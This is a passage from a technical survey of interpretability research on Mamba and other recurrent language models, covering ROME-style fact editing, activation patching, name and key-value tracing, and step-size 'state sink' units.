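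The covariance determines which keys' outputs the edit changes least. Suppose many keys in ordinary text lie near $(0.6, 0.8)$, so that $C$ has rows $(4.24, 4.32)$ and $(4.32, 6.76)$. The total squared length of the keys along $(0.6, 0.8)$ is then ten times that at right angles to it. The same edit moves the output for $(0.6, 0.8)$ only to $(0.51, 0.89)$. However, it moves the output for $(0,1)$, which the simpler edit left unchanged, to $(0.64, 0.36)$. An edit can therefore do little harm on common text and still damage the outputs for rare inputs.

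### Finding the key and the value

To compute the key, Meng and colleagues use the model to generate 50 random texts of 2 to 10 tokens and add the subject's name to the end of each. They record the matrix's input at the last token of the name and average it over the 50 texts, because this input also depends on the text before the name.

They find the value by gradient descent with all weights frozen. They replace the matrix's output at the subject's last token with a vector, then adjust that vector to make the new answer likely after each of the random texts. A second term in the objective penalizes changes to the model's predictions for "Emmanuel Macron is a", to preserve the rest of what the model represents about him. They then use the formula to insert the finished pair into the weights.

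An edit works in only one direction. Changing the model's completion of "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" leaves its completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" unchanged, so changing both takes two edits.

### Which matrix replaces the MLP's

In a transformer, ROME edits the MLP matrix that writes to the residual stream. A Mamba block has three large matrices that could be edited instead, and Sharma and colleagues tried each one. The sizes below are for Mamba-2.8b.

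| Matrix | Key | Where its output goes |
|---|---|---|
| $W_a$, recurrent half of the input projection | Normalized residual stream, 2,560 numbers | Short convolution, then the recurrent state |
| $W_g$, gate half of the input projection | The same 2,560 numbers | Output gate at the same position |
| $W_o$, output projection | Recurrent output times gate, 5,120 numbers | Residual stream at the same position |

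Editing $W_a$ has the most side effects because its output feeds $x_t$. Like a patch to $x_t$, the edit changes the decay and read-out as well as the write, and the convolution carries the change to the next three positions.

An edit to $W_g$ can only rescale what the layer has already read from its state at that token, so it can't add anything to a channel whose recurrent output is zero. It can make a channel's output much larger, but it can only produce a small output of the opposite sign, because SiLU never falls below about −0.28.

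Like an edit to the MLP matrix, an edit to $W_o$ can add any vector to the residual stream. But it requires a larger covariance matrix, with 5,120 rows and columns, which can be inverted only if the text sample provides 5,120 linearly independent keys.

Before the editing results, Sharma and colleagues saw two reasons to edit $W_g$. In their traces, the gate's pattern was the closest to that of a transformer's MLPs, though the resemblance was weak. The gate's output also skips the layer's convolution and state, much as an MLP's output reaches attention only through the residual stream. The second reason applies equally to $W_o$.

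An edit to any of these matrices applies at every token, including those unrelated to the subject. With $W_a$, the small effects at unrelated tokens enter the layer's own state, where they can add up. If every token added 1% of the edit's full effect in the same direction, and the state kept 99% of its value from one token to the next, the total would approach the full effect. In practice many of these small effects probably cancel, but if they didn't, tests on short prompts wouldn't show the problem.

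### What the scores measure

The sweep uses CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts for models to learn, which Meng and colleagues built for this purpose. Each edit gets three scores:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the edited prompt.
- Generalization applies the same test to paraphrases of the prompt, with unrelated text in front of them.
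- Specificity uses nearby subjects for which the old answer is true, and counts how often the model still finds it more probable than the new one. For an edit that changes the country of Paris, a nearby subject would be Marseille.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity, so a single low value reduces it sharply. For example, when Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, efficacy was 100%, generalization 87.9% and specificity 40.4%. The harmonic mean of these scores is 65.1, compared with an ordinary average of 76.1.

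Before any edit, GPT-2 XL already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of cases, and its specificity was 78.1%. After ROME, efficacy was 100%, generalization was 96.4%, and specificity, which is measured on nearby subjects, was 75.4%, a drop of 2.7 points. All three scores compare only two answers, so an edit can score well even if the model would generate a third.

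### The sweep over Mamba's layers

Sharma and colleagues edited each of the first 2,000 CounterFact examples in Mamba-2.8b, once for every combination of matrix and layer. They plot the scores as curves and describe the main patterns in the text.

All three matrices gave high overall scores across a range of early to middle layers. $W_o$ did best, with better generalization than the others and competitive specificity. Edits to $W_g$ could also insert facts, but their efficacy and generalization fell suddenly at some middle layers. Edits to $W_a$ generalized poorly in early layers, where the other two did well. Sharma and colleagues' project page lists the weakness of $W_a$ as specificity, but the paper's detailed account lists it as generalization. For $W_g$ and $W_o$, generalization and the overall score fell after about layer 43.

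$W_a$ and $W_g$ receive the same input, so ROME uses the same key and covariance for both in any given layer. A badly chosen key therefore can't explain why $W_a$ generalizes worse in early layers, and the reason must lie in what happens to the output. A $W_a$ edit may change how the layer treats older context. ROME fits the new value with short texts before the name, so the longer unrelated text in the paraphrases may change the value's effect. But this doesn't explain why the problem is limited to early layers.

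The sudden drops for $W_g$ are consistent with a gate that can only scale the recurrent output. If a layer reads little from its state at the subject's last token, no gate value can insert the new fact. The experimenters could check this by comparing the size of the recurrent output in layers where editing fails and in neighboring layers.

The decline after layer 43 matches the trace and knockout results, which show subject information moving to later positions in layers 43 to 48. The effect of an edit to $W_g$ or $W_o$ in one of those layers has to reach the end of the prompt through the remaining layers above it.

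The results may not carry over to Mamba-2, where editing only the weights that produce $x_t$ would not change the decay, $B$ or $C$. The weakness of $W_a$ in early layers could therefore disappear.

### Whether tracing predicts where an edit works

Edits work best in $W_o$, but this doesn't show that facts are stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of inference in transformers and found that it fails.

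Meng and colleagues found that, averaged across facts, tracing effects in GPT-2 XL were strongest in the middle layers, and edits there generalized best. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing predicts editing success for individual facts. They took 652 facts that the transformer GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and edited it with ROME in nine different layers. They measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

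Edits to a layer of GPT-J generally did not work better on facts that tracing locates in that layer, as they should if an edit works by replacing what the layer stores. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

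Those percentages arose partly because ROME averaged above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The contrast with the last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. But the conclusion held for other editing methods, for which the layer explained less. Across five versions of the editing problem and four methods, tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came when the experimenters edited the model's response to the same noisy input that tracing uses.

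Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, and write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a mechanism that would allow this. The paper reports that in GPT-2 XL, ROME inserts a signal 35 times the normal size at the edited layer, and attention in later layers then contributes far more to the new answer than it would for an ordinary fact. Mamba has no attention, but its upper layers could respond similarly to an oversized signal by writing it strongly to their states. Comparing the size of those writes before and after an edit would test this.

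The Mamba results mostly support Hase and colleagues. Edits to three different matrices score highly over many layers, which doesn't suggest that each fact has one location. The clearest case is $W_a$, which feeds the recurrent path, because its edits score highly even though restoring the recurrent output at the subject had only a weak effect in the traces. These two results don't clearly contradict each other, since an edit to $W_a$ also changes the state that later tokens read, and restoring the recurrent output at one token leaves that state unchanged.

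The tracing results could have been used to explain either outcome of the comparison between $W_g$ and $W_o$. If editing $W_g$ had worked better, the explanation would have been that the gate's effect was concentrated at the subject. Editing $W_o$ worked better, and Sharma and colleagues pointed out that the block output has a stronger effect at the subject than the gate does. A simpler explanation is that an edit to $W_o$ can add any vector to the residual stream, whether or not the original fact came from that matrix.

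Tracing and editing did both place the upper limit near layer 43, after which it is too late to intervene. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' objection, since they accept that tracing identified the subject's last token as a good place to edit. Tracing can show this limit without showing which earlier layer is best for editing a particular fact.

The published Mamba curves also cannot be used to test the objection fact by fact, because Sharma and colleagues traced 400 facts from one dataset, edited 2,000 from another, and reported averages for both. A proper test would use only facts the model knows, trace and edit the same ones, and check within each layer whether facts with larger tracing effects are edited more successfully.

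### More than one edit

A second edit can partly undo the first. In the worked example with $C$ equal to the identity, the first edit changed the output for $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1.4)$. A second rank-one edit that restores this output to $(0.6, 0.8)$ produces a matrix with rows $(0.36, 0.48)$ and $(0.64, 0.52)$. The key from the first edit then gives $(0.36, 0.64)$ instead of the intended $(0, 1)$.

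Repeated editing is a well-known problem in transformers. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing* (2026) describes how edits become less effective and side effects build up as the number of edits grows. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) attributes part of the problem to ROME's exact condition, which makes single edits precise but leads to collapse after many. In tests on longer, free-form facts, *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that models edited with any of the existing methods it compared lost their general abilities within 100 to 200 edits, while models edited with its own method stayed within 1–2% of the original on most tasks after 500. *MEMOIR* (2025) reaches 7,000 successive edits, on four transformer models.

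MEMIT, the successor to ROME for editing many facts, relaxes the exact condition and spreads the change over several layers. With new keys $K_*$ and target values $M$, its update in one layer is

$$\Delta = (M - WK_*)\,K_*^\top\,(C + K_*K_*^\top)^{-1}.$$

For the single edit in the worked example, this moves the output for $(1,0)$ only halfway, to $(0.5, 0.5)$. MEMIT fits the new fact less exactly in order to limit changes to the outputs for the existing keys in $C$.

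The only published work on multiple edits in a recurrent model seems to be an experiment in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), which used MEMIT to change Mamba-2.8b's answers to arithmetic with months. For a typical prompt, "January is followed eight months later by the month of", the edit replaced "September" with a month one, two or three places earlier. Each run made 36 edits in successive batches of four.

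Before editing, the vectors for the twelve months at layer 38 of Mamba-2.8b formed a ring. Nishi and colleagues measured how much the edits changed the distances between these vectors, relative to the original distances. The ring became more distorted when the new answers were further from the correct ones, as it did in the transformer Llama 3 8B. In Llama, scores on a reasoning benchmark also fell. They couldn't run that benchmark on Mamba-2.8b, which wasn't trained to follow instructions.

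This shows that larger changes to facts disturb Mamba's representations more, but every run made the same number of edits, so the effect of accumulating edits on Mamba remains unclear. Nishi and colleagues also don't report efficacy or specificity for Mamba. Some of the distortion could therefore come from edits that worked as intended, since changing the order of the months may require moving their representations. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tracked a recurrent model's accuracy and general abilities through a long series of edits, or to have tried multiple edits on a hybrid.

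### Changing weights and changing the state

Editing the recurrent state is a different operation, although in one architecture the algebra is nearly the same. With no decay and full replacement ($\alpha_t = \beta_t = 1$), the Gated DeltaNet update becomes

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + (v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top.$$

This is ROME's formula with $C$ equal to the identity and a key of length one. Starting from the identity matrix, with the key and value of the worked example, it produces the same matrix, with rows $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. A Gated DeltaNet layer can therefore make the same kind of edit to its state at every token that ROME makes once to the weights. The layer's update has no covariance term to protect other keys, so it also changes anything stored under a similar key. Mamba-2 adds the new value without subtracting the old one. Without decay, its result for the same example would have rows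 $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the key $(1,0)$ would return $(1,1)$, the sum of the old and new values.

A weight edit affects every prompt and lasts until someone changes the weights again. A state edit affects only one context, from the edited position onward. The layer's decay gradually weakens it, and resetting the state removes it. Replacing a name with averaged activations is also temporary, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

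State edits and weight edits also differ within a single conversation. Suppose an experimenter changes the state just after "Michael Jordan" so that the model answers "soccer". If the name comes up again, the model processes it with the original weights and can write "basketball" back into the state. After a successful weight edit, every new mention of Jordan leads to the new answer.

A weight edit doesn't change states the model has already computed. An application might process a long document once, save the resulting state and reuse it for many questions. If someone edits the weights in between, the saved state still contains information about the subject computed with the old weights. An experimenter should therefore rerun the whole prompt from an empty state before judging an edit, and in a hybrid model should also recompute the saved KV cache.

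## Tracing a name or a key from the context to the answer

Unlike a fact stored in the weights, a word in the prompt reaches the model at a known token. When that word is the answer, patching can show which layer carries it to the end of the prompt and at which token it enters that layer's state.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso traced a name from the context to the answer. Their prompt contains "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office", followed by "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", and the answer is "Lucas". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Mamba-370m is the smallest Mamba model that does this task well, with about 96% accuracy on their templates. In the corrupted prompt, "Edwin" replaces "Lucas", so the right answer becomes "Edwin".

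### Three searches that lead to layer 39

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first searched with a resample ablation, in which they replaced the input of one layer at one position with its value from the corrupted run. Averaged over 80 prompts, the answer depended most on layers 0 and 39 of the 48 layers, numbered from 0.

In the second search they removed whole layers by setting their outputs to zero. This experiment has no corrupted answer to compare with, so they measured the probability of the right name among four candidates (the three friends and the replacement), which was 83% in the intact model. Layers 0 and 39 were again indispensable, but most layers weren't. By repeatedly removing whichever layer reduced accuracy least, they could take out about half the network with little effect. The same was true of the transformer GPT-2 Small.

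Neither search distinguishes a layer that moves information between tokens from one that processes each token separately. For the third search, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso corrupted the input to the convolution in every layer and at every position, so that no layer could carry forward information that distinguishes Lucas from Edwin. They then restored the layer that raised accuracy the most, and repeated this until accuracy reached about 90%. They ran the search separately for each combination of template and corruption.

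Layer 39 was always restored first, and it made a large difference. Layers 39 and 15 were in every final set, while layer 0 was absent from 82% of them. Layer 0 therefore matters mostly for what it does to each token in place. Researchers suspect that the first layer of a transformer joins the pieces of words that span several tokens. Layer 0 of Mamba might do this too, but this task would not show it because all the names are single tokens.

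The search takes the best layer at each step, so it doesn't guarantee the smallest set, and a set without layer 15 could exist. The choice of corruption also limits what the search can find. Isaac and Lauren appear twice in both the Lucas prompt and the Edwin prompt, so a layer that detects the repetition carries the same information in both runs and still works when its input is corrupted. With this corruption, the search finds the layers that carry "Lucas", but it can miss the layers that identify Lucas as the friend left over. The two corruptions that change the second sentence also test that step. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do not establish what information moves between tokens before layer 39.

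### The name enters the state one token late

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used cosine similarity to compare each token's write in layer 39 with the layer's state at other positions, to see which writes persist. The writes that stood out came from the token after each name, such as the "and" after "Lucas".

Patching single convolution taps tested whether an earlier layer had already copied the name to the position of "and". The patch that mattered at that position was the one to the previous-token tap, so layer 39's own convolution moves the name. That layer's state receives "Lucas" while the model is processing "and".

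When a name spans several tokens, the similarity plots show the lasting write after its first token rather than its last, but this evidence is only correlational.

*Towards Universality* reports the same delay in Mamba-130m on the induction task. The model reads a random sequence in which token A is followed by B, and when A appears again it should predict B. The experiment used path patching, which replaces one value and lets the change reach the output only through chosen routes, here all those that avoid other layers' states. The state just before the second A was replaced with the state from a run with a different B. In layer 17, this lowered B's logit by 8.1 to 10.2, with no steady decline as the distance between the two A's grew from 8 to 128 tokens. Layer 20 had a smaller effect, which shrank from 2.0 to 0.7 over the same distances. The paper treats the other layers as mostly irrelevant,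 but in its figures, patching layer 12 lowers the logit by about 2 at the two longest distances.

They then worked backwards inside layer 17. The table gives the change in B's logit across the five distances.

| Value replaced in layer 17 | At A | At B | At the token after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the state update, from a run with a different B | 0 | About 0 | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Input to the convolution, from a run with a different B | 0 | −9.1 to −15.2 | About 0 |
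| Input to the convolution, from a run with a different A | −8.3 to −11.4 | −1.5 to 0.7 | About 0 |

Before the convolution, A and B are at their own positions. After it, the information that matters is at the token after B, so the convolution has joined the pair one position late. The paper calls this pattern "off by one". The delay isn't necessary, because the filter already covers both tokens at B. The same model showed this delay in the name task. Neither study explains why it develops.

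Because of the delay, patching at the positions used in transformer studies can give a false null result. In layer 39, an experimenter would miss the name by patching the input of the state update at "Lucas", but would find it by patching the same input at "and".

### What the state patches add

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also inserted corrupted states into the clean run, one layer and one position at a time. In layer 39, the effect began one position after the changed name and lasted to the end of the prompt. When Edwin replaced Lucas, the effect ran from "and" to the final "to".

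The length of this band reveals little about the tokens inside it, because each state patch swaps in everything the layer has kept from the prompt so far, including "Edwin". The start of the band is more informative. Patching the state at "Lucas" has no effect because the name hasn't entered it yet, which agrees with the tap patches.

State patches also can't show at which token layer 39 adds the name to the residual stream, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the block output. Patching that output at one token can't affect later tokens within the same layer. Only the patch at the last token mattered. The layer therefore holds the name in its state and adds it to the residual stream at the last token, where the model has to predict the answer.

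An automated search gave nearly the same result. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing each connection between two layers without running every patch. It multiplies the difference between the sending layer's clean and corrupted outputs by the gradient of the score with respect to the receiving layer's input. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso kept just enough of the highest-scoring connections to reach 85% accuracy. Some of these connections started at layer 39, at positions before the last token. Removing all of those lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%, so they are either spurious or replaceable.

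Layer 39 is a bottleneck for the name, but it depends on a lot of computation in the layers below. Almost every lower layer had a connection to it at each of the five name positions.

### Overwriting a name

If layer 39 takes "Lucas" from the input to its state update at "and", changing that one vector should change the answer. This is where Ensign and Garriga-Alonso swapped names by subtracting one average and adding another, which succeeded in more than 95% of cases. They took each average at the token after the name. (Success meant only that the new name had a higher logit than the old one, not that it was the model's first choice out of the whole vocabulary.)

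The edit leaves the vector at "Lucas" itself unchanged. If layer 39 also took the name from that position, the old name would remain in the state and interfere with the new one. The high success rate is therefore further evidence that the layer uses only the shifted copy.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso kept separate averages for the five places where a name can occur, to test whether the vector also encodes the place. Averages from the first three places were interchangeable, so an average for "Isaac" as the first friend in the list also worked in second or third place. Averages from the fourth and fifth places, in the second sentence, were much less compatible with these. Layer 39 represents Isaac differently as a member of the group and as a giver. The task requires some such distinction, because the model has to avoid the names of the givers.

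The interchangeability may arise because the first three vectors contain no information about order, or because they contain it but later layers tolerate an error. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

An earlier layer seems to mark the second mention. In mamba-370m, the convolution reaches back only two tokens. At "gave", after the fifth name, it covers "and", "Isaac" and "gave". At "went", after the third name, it covers "and", "Lauren" and "went". Neither window includes the period between the sentences, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the layer 39 convolution can't distinguish the fifth place from the third. Their argument has a small gap, because the convolution could use the difference between "gave" and "went". But the first three names are followed by a comma, "and" and "went" respectively, and those differences don't make their vectors incompatible,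 so the conclusion is probably right.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso take the success of the edit as evidence that layer 39 stores names linearly, which they had expected because the update is linear in the state. The edit establishes only that the name behaves like a separate component of the vector entering the recurrence, which an experimenter can subtract and replace without disturbing the rest.

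The edit changes a vector rather than the state itself. In Mamba-1, that vector also sets the step size, $B$ and $C$, so the write to the state isn't a linear function of it. A direct test would be to average the writes for each name and add the difference between the averages to the state at "and", without changing the decays. If this worked as well as the original edit, it would directly support the claim about linear storage.

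### Keys and values in models trained to recall

Mamba-370m was trained on ordinary text, so its behavior could reflect the text as much as the architecture. Arora and colleagues removed that uncertainty by training small models of several architectures on their key-value task, with 32 pairs per prompt and a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. In the shortened example "A 2 C 3 F 9", the query "C" should produce "3".

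Their main models had two layers, 0 and 1, and widths from 16 to 256. They trained each on about 100,000 examples at a range of learning rates and kept the best result. To trace the association, they corrupted the key "C" in the list and restored the clean input to layer 1 at one position. Each position tests a different account of how the model works:

- If restoring the value "3" repairs the answer, layer 0 has already linked the key to its value there, and layer 1 retrieves it. This is induction as transformers do it.
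- If restoring the final query repairs the answer, layer 0 has already done everything.
- If restoring the key repairs the answer, layer 1 does the work by itself.

The table shows the average probability of the correct value, in percent, at a width of 256. Based alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention. DeltaNet is the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet, and H3 and Hyena are older alternatives to attention.

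| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Attention and Based use two layers, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena complete the task in layer 0. H3 hardly learned the task, so its results can't show which mechanism it uses. Training single-layer models confirmed this difference between the architectures. With one layer, attention failed, while Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy, compared with 91.25% with two layers.

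These results depend on the particular trained model as well as the architecture. In the Mamba model of width 32, restoring the key brought the probability back to 70.9%, close to the original 74.4%, so that model used its second layer instead. DeltaNet's score fell from 85.3% at width 64 to 55.5% at width 128 before recovering, which suggests that luck in training affects the scores. The gap between Mamba and DeltaNet at width 256 is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the architectures.

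### Induction through the convolution

Arora and colleagues at first called the Mamba pattern "direct retrieval", in contrast to induction. But patching the input of layer 1 tests only the final output of layer 0, not the steps that produced it. They therefore repeated the restoration at the output of the short convolution, averaging over 64 inputs.

Ten of the Mamba models had learned the task to a useful degree. In nine, the layer 0 convolution moved information about each key to the next key in the list. In "A 2 C 3 F 9", for example, the model links C with 3 while it processes F. The pretrained models show the same delay, combining information about A and B at the token after B. The tenth model moved information about each key to the position of its value, in layer 1.

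Mamba therefore associates the key with the value before retrieving it, but does both within one layer. The convolution joins the key and the value, and the recurrent state carries the pair to the query. Arora and colleagues conclude that this counts as induction, but that depends on the definition, since the term originally described two attention heads in successive layers.

The recurrence in layer 0 needs the convolution because every part of the write comes from a single vector, $x_t$. Without the convolution, $x_t$ at "3" depends only on the token "3", so the layer writes the same thing whether "3" follows "C" or "A". The state then records that a 3 occurred but doesn't directly record its key.

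Arora and colleagues tested this by shortening the filter. Mamba learned the task with a filter of two or more tokens, but failed with a one-token filter or no filter. At "F", a two-token filter covers only "3" and "F", so these models must bring "C" and "3" together in another way, most simply at "3". Mamba therefore doesn't need to link the pair at the next key, though it usually does. A short convolution isn't enough for good recall, because Hyena has one and still did badly.

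### Recall when the key and value are apart

In the list task, a key is always next to its value, which suits a fixed-length filter. Arora and colleagues designed a second task, Associative Treecall, in which the distance between the two varies. A random grammar generates strings in which the last symbol of each phrase is the "parent" of the others, and the model must name a given symbol's parent. They compare this to reading that John had chicken and Mary had pork, and then saying who ate the chicken.

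Mamba did at least as well as every other architecture at every width. With its convolution intact, it again did most of the computation in a single layer. Removing the convolution did much less damage here than in the list task, where Mamba failed without it. At a width of 256, Mamba without the convolution still scored 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based.

The mechanism had changed, since restoring the input to layer 1 at the value's position now recovered most of the performance. The recurrence of layer 0 carried the key to that position, and layer 1 retrieved the pair, as in a transformer. Mamba can therefore learn two-layer induction through its states, although it didn't do so when it had a convolution.

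It isn't clear why the same model couldn't learn this in the list task. Besides distance, the tasks differ in vocabulary size (20 symbols in Treecall versus 8,192 in the list task) and training length (32 passes through the data versus 16). Some pairings in Treecall are also more common than others, so a model can partly guess the answer. When Arora and colleagues withheld a fifth of the possible pairings from training, an attention model of width 256 scored 95.6% on familiar pairings and 68.1% on the withheld ones. Memorization may also account for part of Mamba's 93.4%, though the patches show that Mamba uses the context too.

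### Gathering and aggregating in larger models

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, describe a similar division of labor in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They studied MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a letter. The model has to identify the correct answer, such as "Access Point", and also find the letter in front of it.

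In their account, a "gather" head collects the letter and text of each option at the line break after it. In a later layer, an "aggregate" head at the last token selects the line break after the correct option. In Mamba-1, which has no heads, single channels play these roles.

Bick and colleagues first removed as many of each model's upper layers as they could while keeping its MMLU score. In the last two remaining layers, they removed all heads except the few they had identified, and then removed those too. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent; guessing scores 25.

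| Model | Both kept | Gather heads removed | Aggregate heads removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B (Mamba-2) | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B (Mamba-1) | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

The kept heads are a tiny part of each model: one of each kind in Llama, and four channels of each kind, out of 8,192 per layer, in Falcon-Mamba. Bick and colleagues describe accuracy as near-random after any removal in all three models, but in the two recurrent models this is true only when both kinds are removed. With one kind left, accuracy stays 11 to 17 points above chance, so something else in these models must partly compensate for the missing kind.

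Removing heads shows only that they matter, so Bick and colleagues tested their account of what the heads do by restricting the hidden attention of the remaining heads. Gather heads could read only from within an option, and aggregate heads only from the line breaks. The restricted models were as accurate as the unmodified ones, which is good evidence that the heads work as described.

Bick and colleagues present this as a contrast with Arora and colleagues' finding of direct retrieval, and attribute the difference to shallow models and artificial tasks. But both groups find association followed by retrieval, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The small models do both in one layer, while Falcon-Mamba uses layers 35 and 36 of its 64. The length of the material may be one reason. A four-token filter at the line break can't reach back to the letter of an option such as "B. Access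 Point", so an earlier layer's state has to carry it. But the Treecall models with intact convolutions mostly used one layer even though distances varied, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

Bick and colleagues also ranked heads by how much removing each one hurt a key-value recall test, then removed many at once from the full models. Removing 30 heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 68.1% to 38.7%, but Llamba-8B's only from 60.7% to 58.1%. They infer that recurrent models spread retrieval over many weak heads. However, none of the three Llamba heads that mattered in the pruned model is among the 50 in their published ranking. If the experiment followed that ranking, it left those three in place, so the small drop doesn't show that Llamba works well without them.

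They also replaced recurrent layers with attention in a version of Llamba whose layers had each learned separately to imitate the matching Llama layer. This version scored 33% on MMLU. Substituting Llama's own layer 17 raised the score to 50%, and substituting just one head of that layer raised it to 44%, while most other layers made little difference or lowered it. These results locate what the imitation had failed to learn. They don't show a limit on recurrent layers in general, because the fully trained Llamba reaches 60.7% without any attention. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) applies the finding to model design, using the damage from removing single heads to identify the ones that matter for retrieval.

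## Intervening on the gates, and testing whether the located units are the only ones

Bick and colleagues used two methods to find retrieval heads in Llamba and got two sets with no heads in common. Someone who had used only one method could have reported its set as the heads responsible for retrieval. The most direct test of this problem in Mamba is *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang's revision of *Detection vs. Execution* (Jiang, 2026). They selected units by how their step sizes respond to certain tokens, intervened on those units at several sites, and then checked whether a different set would have worked as well.

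### The state sink

Many transformers give the first token far more attention than its content warrants, a pattern called an attention sink. The usual explanation is that the attention weights at each position must sum to 1, so a head's weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. Jiang cites work on a transformer whose heads gave the first token 46.7% of their attention on average. In a version with a gate on each head's output, the average was only 4.8%.

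Nothing in Mamba has to sum to 1, but its step sizes are likewise unusually large on boundary tokens, such as newlines and the special token that marks the start of a document. Jiang and Zhang call this the state sink. Gu and Dao describe one use for a large step size at a boundary: Mamba can reset its state when unrelated texts follow one another in the same input. A model with constant decay lets the old text leak into the new one.

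A reset can't be the whole explanation, though. If the document-start token comes first in the input, the state is still empty and the decay has nothing to erase, so a large step size can matter there only through its effect on the write to the state.

Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, found a first-token sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B by measuring hidden attention instead of step sizes. The two measures are related. For a channel with decay rate $a$, the weight that position $t$ gives to the first token is proportional to

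$$\Delta_1\, e^{-a(\Delta_2 + \cdots + \Delta_t)}.$$

A large step size on the first token strengthens its link to every later position, while a large step size on a newline weakens all links between tokens before it and tokens after it. A channel with a strong state sink on newlines should therefore have a weak first-token sink in long texts.

In Falcon-Mamba-7B, the concentration on the first token increases with depth and dominates the later layers. Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a theorem in which the vectors of later tokens converge, layer by layer, on the first token's direction or its opposite. The theorem leaves out the convolution and the output gate, and it assumes that all channels share one step size and one decay rate, so it can't explain why only some channels respond to boundary tokens.

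### How the study selects units

The unit is a channel in Mamba-1 and a head in Mamba-2, because those are the parts with their own step size. A single step size controls 16 state numbers in Mamba-1 but 8,192 in the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, where, according to *GHOST* (2026), each head has 64 channels with 128 state numbers each.

Jiang and Zhang ran 30 documents from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through the model and recorded each unit's input to the softplus function. They averaged this value separately over four classes of token: document-start tokens, newlines, punctuation and words preceded by whitespace. From each average they subtracted the unit's average on a reference set of other tokens. A unit counts as responding to a class if the difference is above 0.5. Units that respond only to the document-start token are "BOS (beginning-of-sequence) specialists",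 units that respond to two classes are "dual", and units that respond to more are generalists.

The 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 has 5,120 heads, of which 254 (5%) are BOS specialists and 1,810 (35%) are dual. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, about 29% of channels are BOS specialists, or roughly 1,500 per layer. Ablating the specialists therefore removes a much larger part of Mamba-1 than of Mamba-2.

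Jiang justifies the threshold by noting that softplus(0.5) is about 0.97, a large step size. But the threshold applies to a difference. A unit whose input rises from −4 to −3.4 on document-start tokens also passes, although its step size rises only from 0.018 to 0.033. A labeled unit therefore has a larger step size at the start of a document but may still write very little there.

### What each intervention changes

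| Intervention | Mamba-1 channel | Mamba-2 head |
|---|---|---|
| Set the output gate to zero | The channel adds nothing to the residual stream, but its state keeps updating | The same, for all the head's channels |
| "Zero the step size" | The step size is exactly 0, so the state neither decays nor receives a write | The input-dependent part is 0, and the learned bias sets a constant, positive step size |
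| Set the step size to its median | Boundary tokens get a typical step size | The same |

The second row shows the mismatch in labels noted earlier, which matters a great deal when the setting applies to a whole text. The state of a Mamba-1 channel then starts at zero and stays there, leaving only the direct term $Dx_t$, so the channel has no memory. A Mamba-2 head under the same label still decays and writes at a constant rate, and has lost only its ability to treat some tokens differently from others. Even with no bias, its step size would be about 0.69, the softplus of zero.

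The median setting is a better basis for comparing the architectures because it leaves both with a working memory and removes what is special about boundary tokens. However, Jiang and Zhang don't define this setting, so anyone repeating the experiment has to decide which tokens to take the median over.

Zeroing the gate for some heads in Mamba-2 enlarges the outputs of the others, because the layer normalizes before the output projection. If the zeroed heads supplied half of the sum of squares, the remaining outputs would grow by a factor of 1.41. Zeroing a comparison set of equally many heads with weak outputs would cause hardly any growth.

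In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) intervene at the same site to raise benchmark scores. They apply a factor of 2 or 5 to activations that vary with the step size, which doesn't test whether the unmodified model relies on those activations.

### The heads matter, but their step sizes hardly do

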